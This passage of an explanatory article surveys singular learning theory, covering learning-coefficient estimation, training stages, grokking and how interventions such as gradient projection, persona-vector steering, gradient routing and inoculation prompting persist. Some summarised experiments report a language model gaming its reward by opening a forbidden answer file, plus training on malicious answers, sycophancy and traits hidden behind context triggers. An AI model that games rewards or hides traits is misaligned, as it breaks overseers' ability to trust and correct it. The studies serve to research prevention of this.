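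Ji and colleagues first used non-geometric methods to work out how the model does this. By removing components and replacing parts of their outputs, they identified a circuit of 26 components in five stages. The circuit reads the tokens, keeps track of the open brackets and produces the answer. As a check, they deleted the part of the signal that records the open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at around 60%.

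They then tried standard SGLD. They required the draws to have an average divergence from the model's original predictions of at most 0.02, with similar limits on changes in loss and accuracy. With the reference software's standard settings, none of the 48 chains ended within these limits. The smaller of the two step sizes moved a typical weight by about three times its original size, and the larger by about seven times.

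The cause is the random wandering described earlier. Over 160 steps with η = 0.00001, noise alone moves each weight by about 0.04, which is about three times the typical size of the model's weights. The weights in Lau and colleagues' largest deep linear networks had a typical size of about 1, so a wander of 0.03 was roughly 3%. SGLD's success there is little evidence that it works when noise moves the weights so far relative to their size.

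Almost all of the estimates under the standard settings were also negative, because the gradient term was fine-tuning the model on the small set of bracket strings. Strengthening the pull towards the original weights, γ, didn't solve the problem. Holding the draws to a displacement of 5% took a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had almost no influence on where they went. These results show that the default settings can't be trusted without checking how far the weights have moved. They come from short runs on five components and the full model, at four checkpoints, so they don't prove that every published estimate for a large model has the same fault.

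Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with direct Gaussian draws around the checkpoint, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, and checked that each draw preserved the predictions. They also replaced the training loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, so unfinished training can't cause negative estimates. The curvature of this loss is the Fisher information.

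### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

Within the region where predictions are preserved, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. For draws with a radius of 2.5% of the typical weight size, the Fisher approximation predicted the average loss to within 0.04%. The next correction, from fourth-power terms, was 0.032% of the LLC estimate at the highest temperature setting where Ji and colleagues measured it. They could therefore calculate the soft count from the spectrum of Fisher eigenvalues, without sampling from the posterior. They recovered the spectrum for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a numerical method that uses a few random vectors.

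The spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions. The number of directions that passed the threshold grew about 16-fold as nβ/γ increased from 10,000 to 1,000,000, with no sign of levelling off. The count at any one setting is reproducible, but it isn't the component's λ, because it keeps changing with nβ/γ.

To test whether geometry matched function, Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. At the end of training, an LLC estimate from a reliable but slow sampler agreed moderately well with these effects. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the 144 components in the same order. But the same estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature does. The soft-count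 formula predicts this, because nearly every s was small at the temperature they used.

The correlation with the effect of removal fell from 0.64 on the artificial strings to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where it was slightly negative among the attention heads. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on ordinary text, and they scored only 177 closing brackets there, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The result also depended on how they scaled the draws. When they moved every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to its matrix's typical size, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. Because the choice of coordinates changes both correlations this much, they are weak evidence about the network itself.

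Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's curvature and importance changed at the same times during training. They compared the changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step. As a control, they compared each component's curvature with the typical component's importance instead of its own.

| Measure of a component | Correlation with changes in its own importance | Correlation with changes in the typical component's importance |
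|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (total curvature) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft count at nβ/γ = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace tracks the typical component's importance about as well as it tracks the component's own, so most of the 0.51 reflects a trend shared across the whole model. The soft count is better in this respect because it is more specific to the component. The third measure does best, but that result is almost guaranteed because it measures how quickly predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly, and removing the component scales that output to zero.

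The soft count's correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, where it would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained. For example, suppose a model's output is sθ, with θ = 1. There is one constrained direction, so λ is ½ for any nonzero s, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows with s².

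Some signals went beyond curvature. When Ji and colleagues removed pairs of circuit components together, the part of the effect that curvature didn't explain correlated at about 0.15 with a higher-order geometric measure, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. They also ran SGLD on every component with settings that moved the weights far outside the safe region. Those estimates rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46, higher than for any local measure, but only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. SGLD may be measuring something real about the wider landscape with these settings, but not the local degeneracy that the theory defines.

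For Pythia-1B, the LLC estimates added almost nothing to the Fisher spectrum. This doesn't contradict the theory, because no measurement on this model got close enough to the limit of vanishing loss to distinguish a direction where the loss grows as the fourth power from one where it follows a very shallow parabola. The study also covers only one model and one task, and it mostly moved one component at a time, which would hide any degeneracy that involves several components together.

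### Finding the constrained directions

Curvature can show more than an LLC estimate about where a network is constrained, because each Fisher eigenvalue has an eigenvector, a specific direction in parameter space. Ji and colleagues examined what the constraints protect, though they did not catalogue these directions. For one late attention head, they took random weight changes and kept only the part of the resulting output that distinguishes between types of closing bracket. This three-dimensional part shifted the predictions 67% as much as the full change did, compared with about 3% for random 94-dimensional subspaces. On ordinary text, the same three dimensions accounted for only 5%, so the head's weights are constrained for different reasons on different data. These percentages are rough because the experiment used eight random weight changes on each kind of text.

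How constrained a component is also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints into hybrid models to find out why a component's Fisher trace changed during training. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, weights in earlier layers for 35%, and weights elsewhere in the network, mostly in later layers, for 44%. Late in training the traces rose, even though changes to the components' own weights would have lowered them. A direction that is free at one checkpoint can therefore become constrained later without any change to the weights it involves.

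## How does degeneracy change while a network trains?

The model that predicts a·b·x shows how training can make the loss depend on a parameter that previously had no effect on it, even though the data stay the same. Suppose the right answer is x. While b is 0, the output is 0 whatever a is, so the loss does not depend on a. Once b has grown to 1, the output depends on a, which must also be 1 to give the right answer, and moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005.

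Researchers look for the same thing in larger networks by estimating λ at a series of checkpoints. Roughly, a rising estimate means that the loss constrains more directions, or constrains them more tightly, while a falling estimate means that some directions have become freer.

### Estimating λ away from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The definition fails at a = b = 0 in the model above, where the gradient is zero but about half of the nearby settings have a lower loss. As ε goes to zero, the settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at that point still fill about half of the ball around it, so there is no exponent to measure.

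The sampling estimator returns a number anyway. For a direction in which the loss has slope g and curvature h at the checkpoint, the quadratic calculation from the previous section now gives

½ · s/(1 + s) − (nβg)² · (2 + s) / (2γ(1 + s)²), where s = nβh/γ.

The first term is the soft count of constrained directions, as before. The second term appears because the draws move downhill, which lowers their average loss. Its size depends strongly on nβ. Suppose the slope is 0.1, the curvature is 1 and γ is 100. At nβ = 72,000, which Lau and colleagues' rule gives for a million examples, the estimate is about −360. At nβ = 22 it is 0.05, compared with 0.09 if the slope were zero.

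The low value of nβ is close to the one that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* to follow a small language model through training. They replaced the dataset size in the usual rule with the batch size of 100, because the usual rule forces the sampler to take very small steps. As a result, shallow directions add little to the estimate. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.5 to add half of its maximum.

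A larger γ keeps the draws from moving to better solutions, which makes the estimates stable. But once γ is large, raising it further shrinks both terms of the formula in about the same proportion, so the estimates don't become a purer measure of constraint.

The case for using the estimator at these checkpoints is mostly empirical. Lau and colleagues recovered known values at points found by SGD, which may not be exact minima, and Chen and colleagues got mostly sensible values further away. Hoogland and colleagues also saw stable estimates throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. They call the theoretical explanation an open problem, and suggest that the estimate may describe a different landscape in which the current parameters are at a critical point. Without such an explanation, it is safest to read these curves as soft counts of the steeper directions,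 with some error caused by the slope. The problems that Ji and colleagues found with SGLD in Pythia-1B could also affect these curves.

### Five stages in each of two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, a language model and a regression model. The language model had two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The regression model had about 50,000 parameters. Each of its inputs was a series of examples (x, y) in which y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The weights differed between series, so the model had to learn them from the examples in its input (in-context learning).

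They estimated λ along each run, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step reached zero.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ estimate | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Began to use position; learned common three- and four-token sequences |
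| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Two first-layer heads turned to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Two second-layer heads completed a copying circuit |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict about zero, whatever the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned from the examples in context |
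| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; many scaling weights fell to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, spreading to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The copying circuit, known as an induction circuit, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After the fourth stage, for example, the language model was better at completing the name "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in the passage.

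The second regression stage is the clearest case of directions becoming constrained. Each constrained direction adds at most ½ to the estimate, so a rise of 149 takes roughly 300 newly constrained directions, and more if some of them are shallow. The explanation from the a·b model plausibly applies here. While the network predicts zero for all examples, many of the weights that could compare examples have little effect on its output. Once later weights use the comparison, changing the weights that compute it raises the loss. If someone had altered those weights at step 1,000, the loss gradient might have counteracted the change only weakly at the time but strongly by step 40,000.

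The estimate of λ is a net total, so it does not identify which directions have changed. Some can become free while a larger number become constrained. Many directions can also become free again, as seems to have happened in the third and fourth regression stages. Many weights in the network's final normalisation layer, which rescales each internal signal before the output, fell to zero. The output then depended on only a handful of signals, and the weights that fed the others no longer affected it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ. They add that current theories of how networks develop do not account for stages in which λ falls, although a lower λ at the same loss would lower the free energy.

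Across five runs of each model, with different starting weights and batch orders, the regression model always went through the same five stages and the language model always went through the same first four. In three of the five language runs, the last stage split further. Small changes in the estimated learning coefficient are less reliable, because repeated estimates for the regression model differed by about 4.2 on average, which is more than the whole change in its fifth stage.

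It is harder to judge how well the stages match changes in the model, because they cover the whole of training and every development therefore falls inside one of them. A better test is whether developments start at the boundaries. The language model began to use position at the first boundary. Until then, removing the position signal made almost no difference, but afterwards it began to worsen the model's predictions. Other developments crossed boundaries. The heads of the copying circuit began to use each other's outputs in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed, and the previous-token heads kept developing through the third and fourth stages.

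Hoogland and colleagues call their results "suggestive evidence" of a link and leave the question of cause to future work. The a·b model shows why timing alone can't answer that question. As b grows, the predictions improve and a becomes constrained. The growth of b causes both changes, and the loss of freedom does not itself improve the predictions.

### A general solution that gives way to a memorised one

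Every series given to the regression model above had a new set of weights. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew the weights from a fixed list of M vectors, each with eight numbers. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for each of many values of M, using series of up to 16 examples.

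A network can solve this task in two ways. It can memorise the list and average the M vectors, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples so far. Or it can ignore the list and estimate the vector from the examples by ridge regression, which works for any vector. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows because a longer random list more closely resembles the distribution it came from.

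With only a few vectors, the networks moved almost directly to the memorised solution. When the number of vectors, M, was between 16 and 128, their loss on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised towards the memorised solution. The loss began to rise at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 3,180 for M = 32, step 9,200 for M = 64 and step 14,700 for M = 128. With 362 vectors or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there for the rest of the 150,000 steps.

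Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by the trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy formula. Ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so it should come first and the memorised solution should replace it later. This explanation requires the memorised solution to have a higher λ at the values of M where the detour happens. Among fully trained networks that had memorised, their estimates of λ rose with M and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours begin. Above M = 32 the estimates unexpectedly stopped rising, which they take as a sign that the networks had memorised the list imperfectly. The estimates compare the endpoints of different runs, so they don't show how λ changes within a single run as it leaves ridge regression.

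The turning points come later for larger M, as the explanation requires, but the learning-rate schedule weakens this evidence. All the turning points between M = 16 and M = 128 came while the learning rate was still rising, so how far a step moved the weights depended on when it happened. The networks that never left ridge regression are a bigger problem, because under the Bayesian account the more accurate solution should eventually be favored for any finite M. Carroll and colleagues list too little training, too little capacity, a loss of the network's ability to change, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but could not determine which was responsible.

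The detour also shows that a network can lose a skill that the training loss doesn't measure. No training series used a vector from outside the list, so losing the ability to handle new vectors did not raise the training loss, while specialising lowered it. As measured by λ, the networks ended up more constrained than they had been at ridge regression, at least for the larger lists, but the new constraints concerned only the listed vectors.

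### Grokking and closed-form values of λ

Grokking instead lowers λ, as the network moves from a memorised solution to a general one while the training loss stays close to zero. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off does not cover such transitions unless the smaller terms in the free energy matter. At equal loss, the leading terms favour the simpler solution from the start, so they do not explain why the network would reach the memorised solution first.

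*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats grokking as a move between basins, which are separate regions of low loss. It separates the question of which basin the posterior favours from the question of when SGD gets there. To address the first, the paper derives formulas for λ in two-layer networks with K hidden neurons that square their activations and learn to add numbers modulo a prime p.

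- For the memorising solution, the derivation holds the first layer at its random starting values and trains only the second. λ is then between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, for K above 2p − 1 and far below p².
- For the generalising solution, both layers vary, and λ is ½K(3p − 1) if the network uses all its neurons in a sufficiently general way.

For the sizes used in the paper's main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution has a λ between about 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalising solution has a λ of 80,896. This is surprising because the theory's account of grokking requires the generalising solution to have the lower λ.

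The two values are not quite comparable. Letting the first layer vary can only raise the memorising value or leave it the same. The generalising value would be lower if the trained network relied on fewer distinct neurons, and with 343 or fewer it would drop below 27,136. The paper describes the second formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The formulas therefore do not establish which basin has the lower λ. Estimates from trained networks increase linearly with both p and K, as the second formula predicts, which supports its scaling but not the order of the two λ values.

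The evidence for the order comes from estimating λ by sampling along the training path. In 100 runs, the networks fitted their training examples almost immediately and generalised much later. On average, the estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The sampler used only training data, so it detected a change that the training loss and accuracy did not show.

The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, also peaked before the networks generalised and followed the λ estimate closely until the end of the transition. After that, λ continued to fall while the trace rose. According to the paper, this is because weight decay keeps simplifying the network while the remaining constrained directions get steeper.

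The λ estimate and the Hessian trace can diverge like this even when no direction is flatter than a parabola. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, and nβ equals γ. If the curvatures change to 200 and 0.1, the trace rises from 101 to about 200, but the soft count falls from 0.75 to 0.54 because the steep direction was already contributing nearly its maximum. The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues also showed a divergence during part of its second stage, when its λ estimate kept rising from about step 20,000 while its curvature fell. In both cases the estimate contains information that the trace lacks, but the full set of Hessian eigenvalues might supply it too.

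Because the peak comes before the networks generalise, it might serve as a warning. But in a single run, one can recognise the peak only after the estimate has started to fall. An average over 100 runs also doesn't show how often an individual run would give a false alarm. Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay from free energy, but the fit was poor.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives rewards, with no right answers to compare its outputs to. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable expected reward and the network's expected reward.

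Their version of the posterior gives each parameter setting a weight of e^(−n·average regret) times the prior, where n is the number of recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the network produced those episodes. To correct for this, the average multiplies each episode's regret by the episode's probability under the candidate setting, divided by its probability under the setting that produced it. Elliott and colleagues prove that this posterior follows the same free energy law, with λ now describing the regret landscape. The theorem also requires that no episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. Random outcomes can break this condition, but it holds when actions have fixed results and the network can represent the best behaviour.

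They then tested two predictions drawn from the theorem. Regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and λ should rise at each drop. The test environment was a grid of 11 by 11 cells in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In the runs they examined most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Training usually passed through three plateaus:

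| Behaviour | Mean λ estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The figures come from 25 networks and agree with both predictions. Elliott and colleagues had chosen the reward settings that gave the largest share of runs with two drops, so the results do not show how common the pattern is. When later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, some networks skipped the middle plateau. The estimate of λ rose when regret dropped, but the theory predicted only the direction of change, not when the drops would come. Elliott and colleagues leave open the exact relation between their posterior and SGD.

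The plateaus show how long a direction can stay free. Random cheese positions were in the training data from the beginning, but for a long time the network's behaviour hardly depended on where the cheese was. In one run, a network stopped at checkpoint 2,000 would have sent the mouse to the corner, although the reward was for reaching the cheese. The weights that later determined where the mouse went became constrained only when the network began to use them.

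On the last plateau, λ fell slowly in every run while the behaviour stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler ways of producing the same behaviour. But λ could also fall without any change in how the network computes its answer, because the same small change in the weights alters the mouse's moves less and less as the probability of the chosen action approaches 1.

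## When does a change made during training persist?

A training-time intervention is a deliberate change to the data, loss, gradients, activations or optimiser settings while a network trains. Singular learning theory has no theorem about interventions, but the shape of the loss suggests which ones should last. A change along a degenerate direction barely affects the loss, so the gradient does little to oppose it during the intervention or reverse it afterwards.

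### A constant push on one parameter

Suppose an intervention pushes one parameter with a constant force f while gradient flow does the rest. On a parabola with gradient k·x, the parameter moves until the gradient balances the push, at f/k. If the gradient is c·x³, it stops at (f/c)^(1/3). On a flat loss nothing balances the push, and the parameter keeps moving at speed f. For a push of 0.001, starting from the minimum:

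| Loss along the direction | Where the parameter stops | Shift after 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola, curvature 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Parabola, curvature 0.001 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Fourth power, c = 1 | 0.1 | 0.082 |
| Flat | never | 0.1 |

The same push moves the parameter 100 times further on the fourth-power loss than on the steep parabola. Holding the parameter at 0.1 on the steep parabola would take a push 100 times stronger and would raise the loss by 0.005 instead of 0.000025. Once the push stops, the shift fades far more slowly on the fourth-power loss than on the steep parabola, and on the flat loss it does not fade.

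After 100 units of time (10,000 SGD steps at a learning rate of 0.01), the last three rows differ by less than a fifth. The result of an intervention of ordinary length therefore depends on how steep the loss is at the distance one wants to move, and hardly at all on whether the direction is truly degenerate or only sloppy. This makes curvature, or an LLC estimate at a suitable temperature, a better guide than λ.

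Finding a suitable direction is also hard. When Shirodkar restricted the sampling estimator to a single dead unit, which should be an easy case, the estimate came out negative and no calibration setting fixed it.

### Cheap to make, cheap to undo

A change along a flat direction can alter the model's behaviour only if the direction is flat because of the training data, and new data can make the loss steep along that direction. In the earlier two-input model, an intervention can move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5) without raising the training loss, but training on examples in which the inputs differ would then move them to (1, 0).

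Even without new data, a change made where the loss is flat can easily be undone. A push of −0.001 for 100 units of time exactly reverses the effect of a push of 0.001 for the same time. Weight decay, gradient noise or later fine-tuning can supply that push, again without resistance from the loss.

The network may also reach the same outputs with different weights. If w₁ is held at zero in the two-input model, training raises w₂ to 1 and the predictions on the training data stay the same. The loss depends on the function the network computes, so blocking one parameter or direction doesn't stop the network from learning a function that other parameters can implement.

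Flatness isn't necessary for a change to last, either. A strong push along a steep direction can carry the parameters over a barrier into another valley, where the gradient of the loss keeps them. So a persistent change isn't by itself evidence of a degenerate direction.

### Removing a concept from the gradient

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to choose what a network learns from each example. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, sets out this plan and the principle of not fighting gradient descent. The essay describes a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate-speak and learns both the maths and the accent. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into directions with readable labels, shows which parts of the gradient concern pirates. According to Goodfire, deleting only those parts eventually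 fails to suppress the accent, because the data still reward pirate-speak and the model finds another way to express it.

The essay reports no experiment on this point, but *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on malicious answers to ordinary questions. They also computed a "persona vector" for the trait, the average activation on malicious answers minus the average on harmless ones. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model from 0 (no trait) to 100. The score was 90.0 after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, and 89.6 when they deleted the gradient's component along the persona vector at every layer and every token. The average cosine between the gradient and the vector had been only 0.012 at the steering layer, which suggests that most of the training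 signal already lay in other directions.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a blocked concept comes back. Its simplest case is a two-layer linear network. An encoder turns the input into hidden signals, a projection P deletes the hidden direction that carries an unwanted feature, and an output layer with weights w reads what is left. The weights into and out of the deleted direction receive no gradient, so they don't change. But the encoder starts writing the feature into the direction that the output layer already reads. It does so at an initial speed of |Pw|·β, which is above zero from the first step, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to the feature.

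One interpretation, in terms of the loss landscape, is that the projection has made the deleted direction perfectly flat but left a slope along others. Goodfire's essay and the two papers do not frame the problem in terms of the LLC. The slope at any moment is proportional to the correlation between the network's remaining errors and the unwanted feature. That correlation lasts until the feature returns if the feature carries information that nothing else does. If permitted features can explain the data equally well, the pressure to rebuild the unwanted feature disappears as the errors shrink.

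Fel and colleagues also solve a case in between, in which the permitted features predict the unwanted one with correlation ρ. The network recovers quickly at first, at rate 1 + ρ, and then slowly, at rate 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.95, it regains 98% of the lost performance in about 1.9 units of time, but by then it uses the unwanted feature only 53% as much as before the block. Most of the remaining reliance returns 39 times more slowly, with a half-life of about 14 units. The two rates are the curvatures of the loss along two directions, which makes the link between degeneracy and persistence explicit, though only in a model small enough to solve by hand. As ρ approaches 1, the direction with curvature 1 − ρ becomes flat, and half of the original reliance never returns.

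One could repeatedly find and delete the rebuilt feature. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small nonlinear network whose best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. When they recomputed the deleted direction every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations) found almost no trace of the feature. But accuracy right after a fresh deletion was 0.80, so the network was still using it. The network had combined the feature with a permitted one, roughly as a product. This product averages out to zero for a linear probe, but the next nonlinear layer can decode it. When they recomputed the direction every 20 steps or more, the feature came back in linear form, and deleting it also damaged the permitted features, leaving accuracy at about 0.50.

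The boundary between these outcomes isn't firm. In five runs in the appendix, refitting every 20 steps also produced the nonlinear code. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the projection, the network could no longer decode the product, and accuracy fell to chance.

### Blocks that hold

If training rebuilds a blocked solution because no other solution can remove the remaining errors, the block should hold when the data allow a second solution that fits equally well. Several of Fel and colleagues' experiments are set up this way.

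In one experiment, Fel and colleagues trained an image model, DINOv2, on 2,066 pictures of birds in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Nothing in the labels separates the bird from the background, just as nothing in the training data separated w₁ from w₂. After ordinary training, the model was right on only 51.6% of pictures in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Fel and colleagues then penalised the output's dependence on the direction that carried the background. With the penalty at the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

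Even here, when the penalty stayed on the original direction, the encoder shifted its representation of the background to a new one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 steps during training raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the answer. The model could earn the maximum reward either by opening the file or by aiming for the lowest number in the interval, which was always the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates. Subtracting an internal "prohibited action" score from the reward nearly eliminated file opening, and the model solved 96–98% of the problems without the file.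 Discarding the offending attempts worked in only one run out of three.

The third experiment had no built-in alternative. Training OLMo 3, an open language model, on a standard set of preference data makes it more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user, even though fewer than 1% of the preferred or rejected replies look sycophantic. With a penalty on the sycophancy direction, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near its original level of sycophancy and reached about the same preference loss and benchmark scores as with ordinary training. Filtering the data gave a much worse trade-off. A similar penalty also worked at 13 and 32 billion parameters.

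The natural interpretation is that the sycophantic and non-sycophantic solutions have nearly the same preference loss, so a modest penalty was enough to choose between them. The matching final losses support that, but they don't show how the loss varies between the two solutions. Fel and colleagues measured losses, accuracies and probe scores, not the LLC or the curvature. They also kept the penalty on throughout training, so the results show that it can block the sycophantic solution while it is applied, not that the change would survive further training without it.

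### Ablating concepts and routing gradients

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which is closely related to gradient projection, deletes chosen concept directions from the activations during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. The two-layer result shows how this could work. The weights that read a deleted direction receive no gradient, so without weight decay they still have their old values when the deletion stops. The fine-tuned model therefore hasn't learned to use the concept for the task through that direction, but if the original model already did, that use returns intact.

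The weakness is again that the concept can return through another direction. The closest evidence comes from Fel and colleagues, who tested LEACE as a comparison method on the bird pictures. They applied it at an intermediate layer of DINOv2 to remove everything a linear probe could use. The original probe then scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and both linear probes worked again within two layers. The test left the deletion in place, so it is only indirect evidence about a method that lifts the deletion.

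Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss unchanged and instead control where the network learns the unwanted material. For chosen examples or tokens, a mask blocks the gradient outside a designated region of certain layers, while the forward computation runs as usual. They delete that region after training.

The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict those stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories, and the ability was harder to restore by fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing also led to a higher loss on other stories. When every forest story was labelled,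 retraining without them was the most robust method.

Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by "absorption". The designated region learns from the labelled stories and then helps to predict the unlabelled ones too, which reduces the errors on those stories and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. This fits Fel and colleagues' result that a network rebuilds a function when the remaining errors still push training towards it. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a model whose separate modules never worked on the same example, and absorption didn't occur.

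The larger test is less decisive. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 dimensions in each of eight layers. Deleting those dimensions raised the loss by 1.687 on virology text and by 1.939 on ordinary text. They repaired the model with 32 steps on ordinary text, then trained it for 20 steps on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.182 above its original value on virology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Some of the removal lasted, but nearly 90% of the initial increase in virology loss was gone after only 52 steps of training.

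Cloud and colleagues measured neither the LLC nor curvature, but one can still connect their method to degeneracy. A network can store the same ability in many different regions at about the same loss, and the masks determine which one it uses. On this reading, the removal lasts to the extent that deleting that region leaves no short downhill path back to the ability. This depends on the slope of the loss after the deletion, so flatness beforehand doesn't guarantee that the removal will last.

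### Steering towards the unwanted trait

In preventative steering, researchers add an unwanted trait's persona vector to the network's activations while fine-tuning on data with that trait, then remove the vector when training ends. Grant and colleagues added the vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fine-tuned it for three epochs on the malicious answers. The trait score was 33.3, compared with 91.7 without steering. On a milder version of the data, the scores were 1.3 with steering and 34.3 without. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

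A simple calculation explains much of this. Before fine-tuning, the loss on the malicious data was lowest when Grant and colleagues added 0.75 times the vector, so fitting the data took about that much more of the trait than the model already had. They trained with twice the vector added. If the loss is lowest at a total of 0.75 and steering adds 2, the weights should learn to contribute −1.25, and that contribution remains when steering stops. Training without steering should leave +0.75. The measured shifts along the vector were −7.0 with steering and +5.7 without. The signs match the prediction, but the ratio of the two shifts is −1.2 rather than −1.7.

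If this account is right, preventative steering works because the loss constrains the direction. The weights shift to cancel the added vector, whereas along a flat direction there would be no gradient to move them. The change then lasts only because training has stopped. Further training on the same data without the vector should bring the trait back, just as a displaced parameter returns to the minimum of a parabola.

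Grant and colleagues also trained without steering, fixing the sign of the gradient along the persona vector so that it always reduced the trait. After one epoch the trait score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fixing the sign so that the gradient always increased the trait gave 97.7, even on data with no malicious content. When training continued beyond one epoch, in both cases the activations moved far along the vector and the model's answers became incoherent. This resembles the flat row of the table of constant pushes, because fixing the sign removes the force that would normally balance the push, and the movement never stops. But the intervention itself created that freedom to move, so the result is not evidence that the original loss was flat along the vector.

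The calculation is incomplete. Deleting the gradient component along the vector during preventative steering raised the trait score only from 23.6 to 43.2, far short of the undefended score, so the steering must also protect in some other way. Steering also weakened the learning of capitalization. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals and steering at the same strength only 50.8%. Grant and colleagues traced how the loss varies with the amount of steering. This comes closer to measuring curvature than anything in the other intervention studies, but it varies the activations rather than the parameters, and they did not estimate the LLC.

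Inoculation prompting achieves a similar result by asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and dropping the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) attributes the effect to lower "optimization pressure" to express the trait in general. Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The prompts reduced the initial loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, which left less for the weights to learn, whereas steering at the usual strength raised the loss to 3.97. *Inoculation Prompting* also warns that a model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. The weights would then still encode the trait, but it would appear on inputs that the usual tests miss.

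### Does a narrow solution last?

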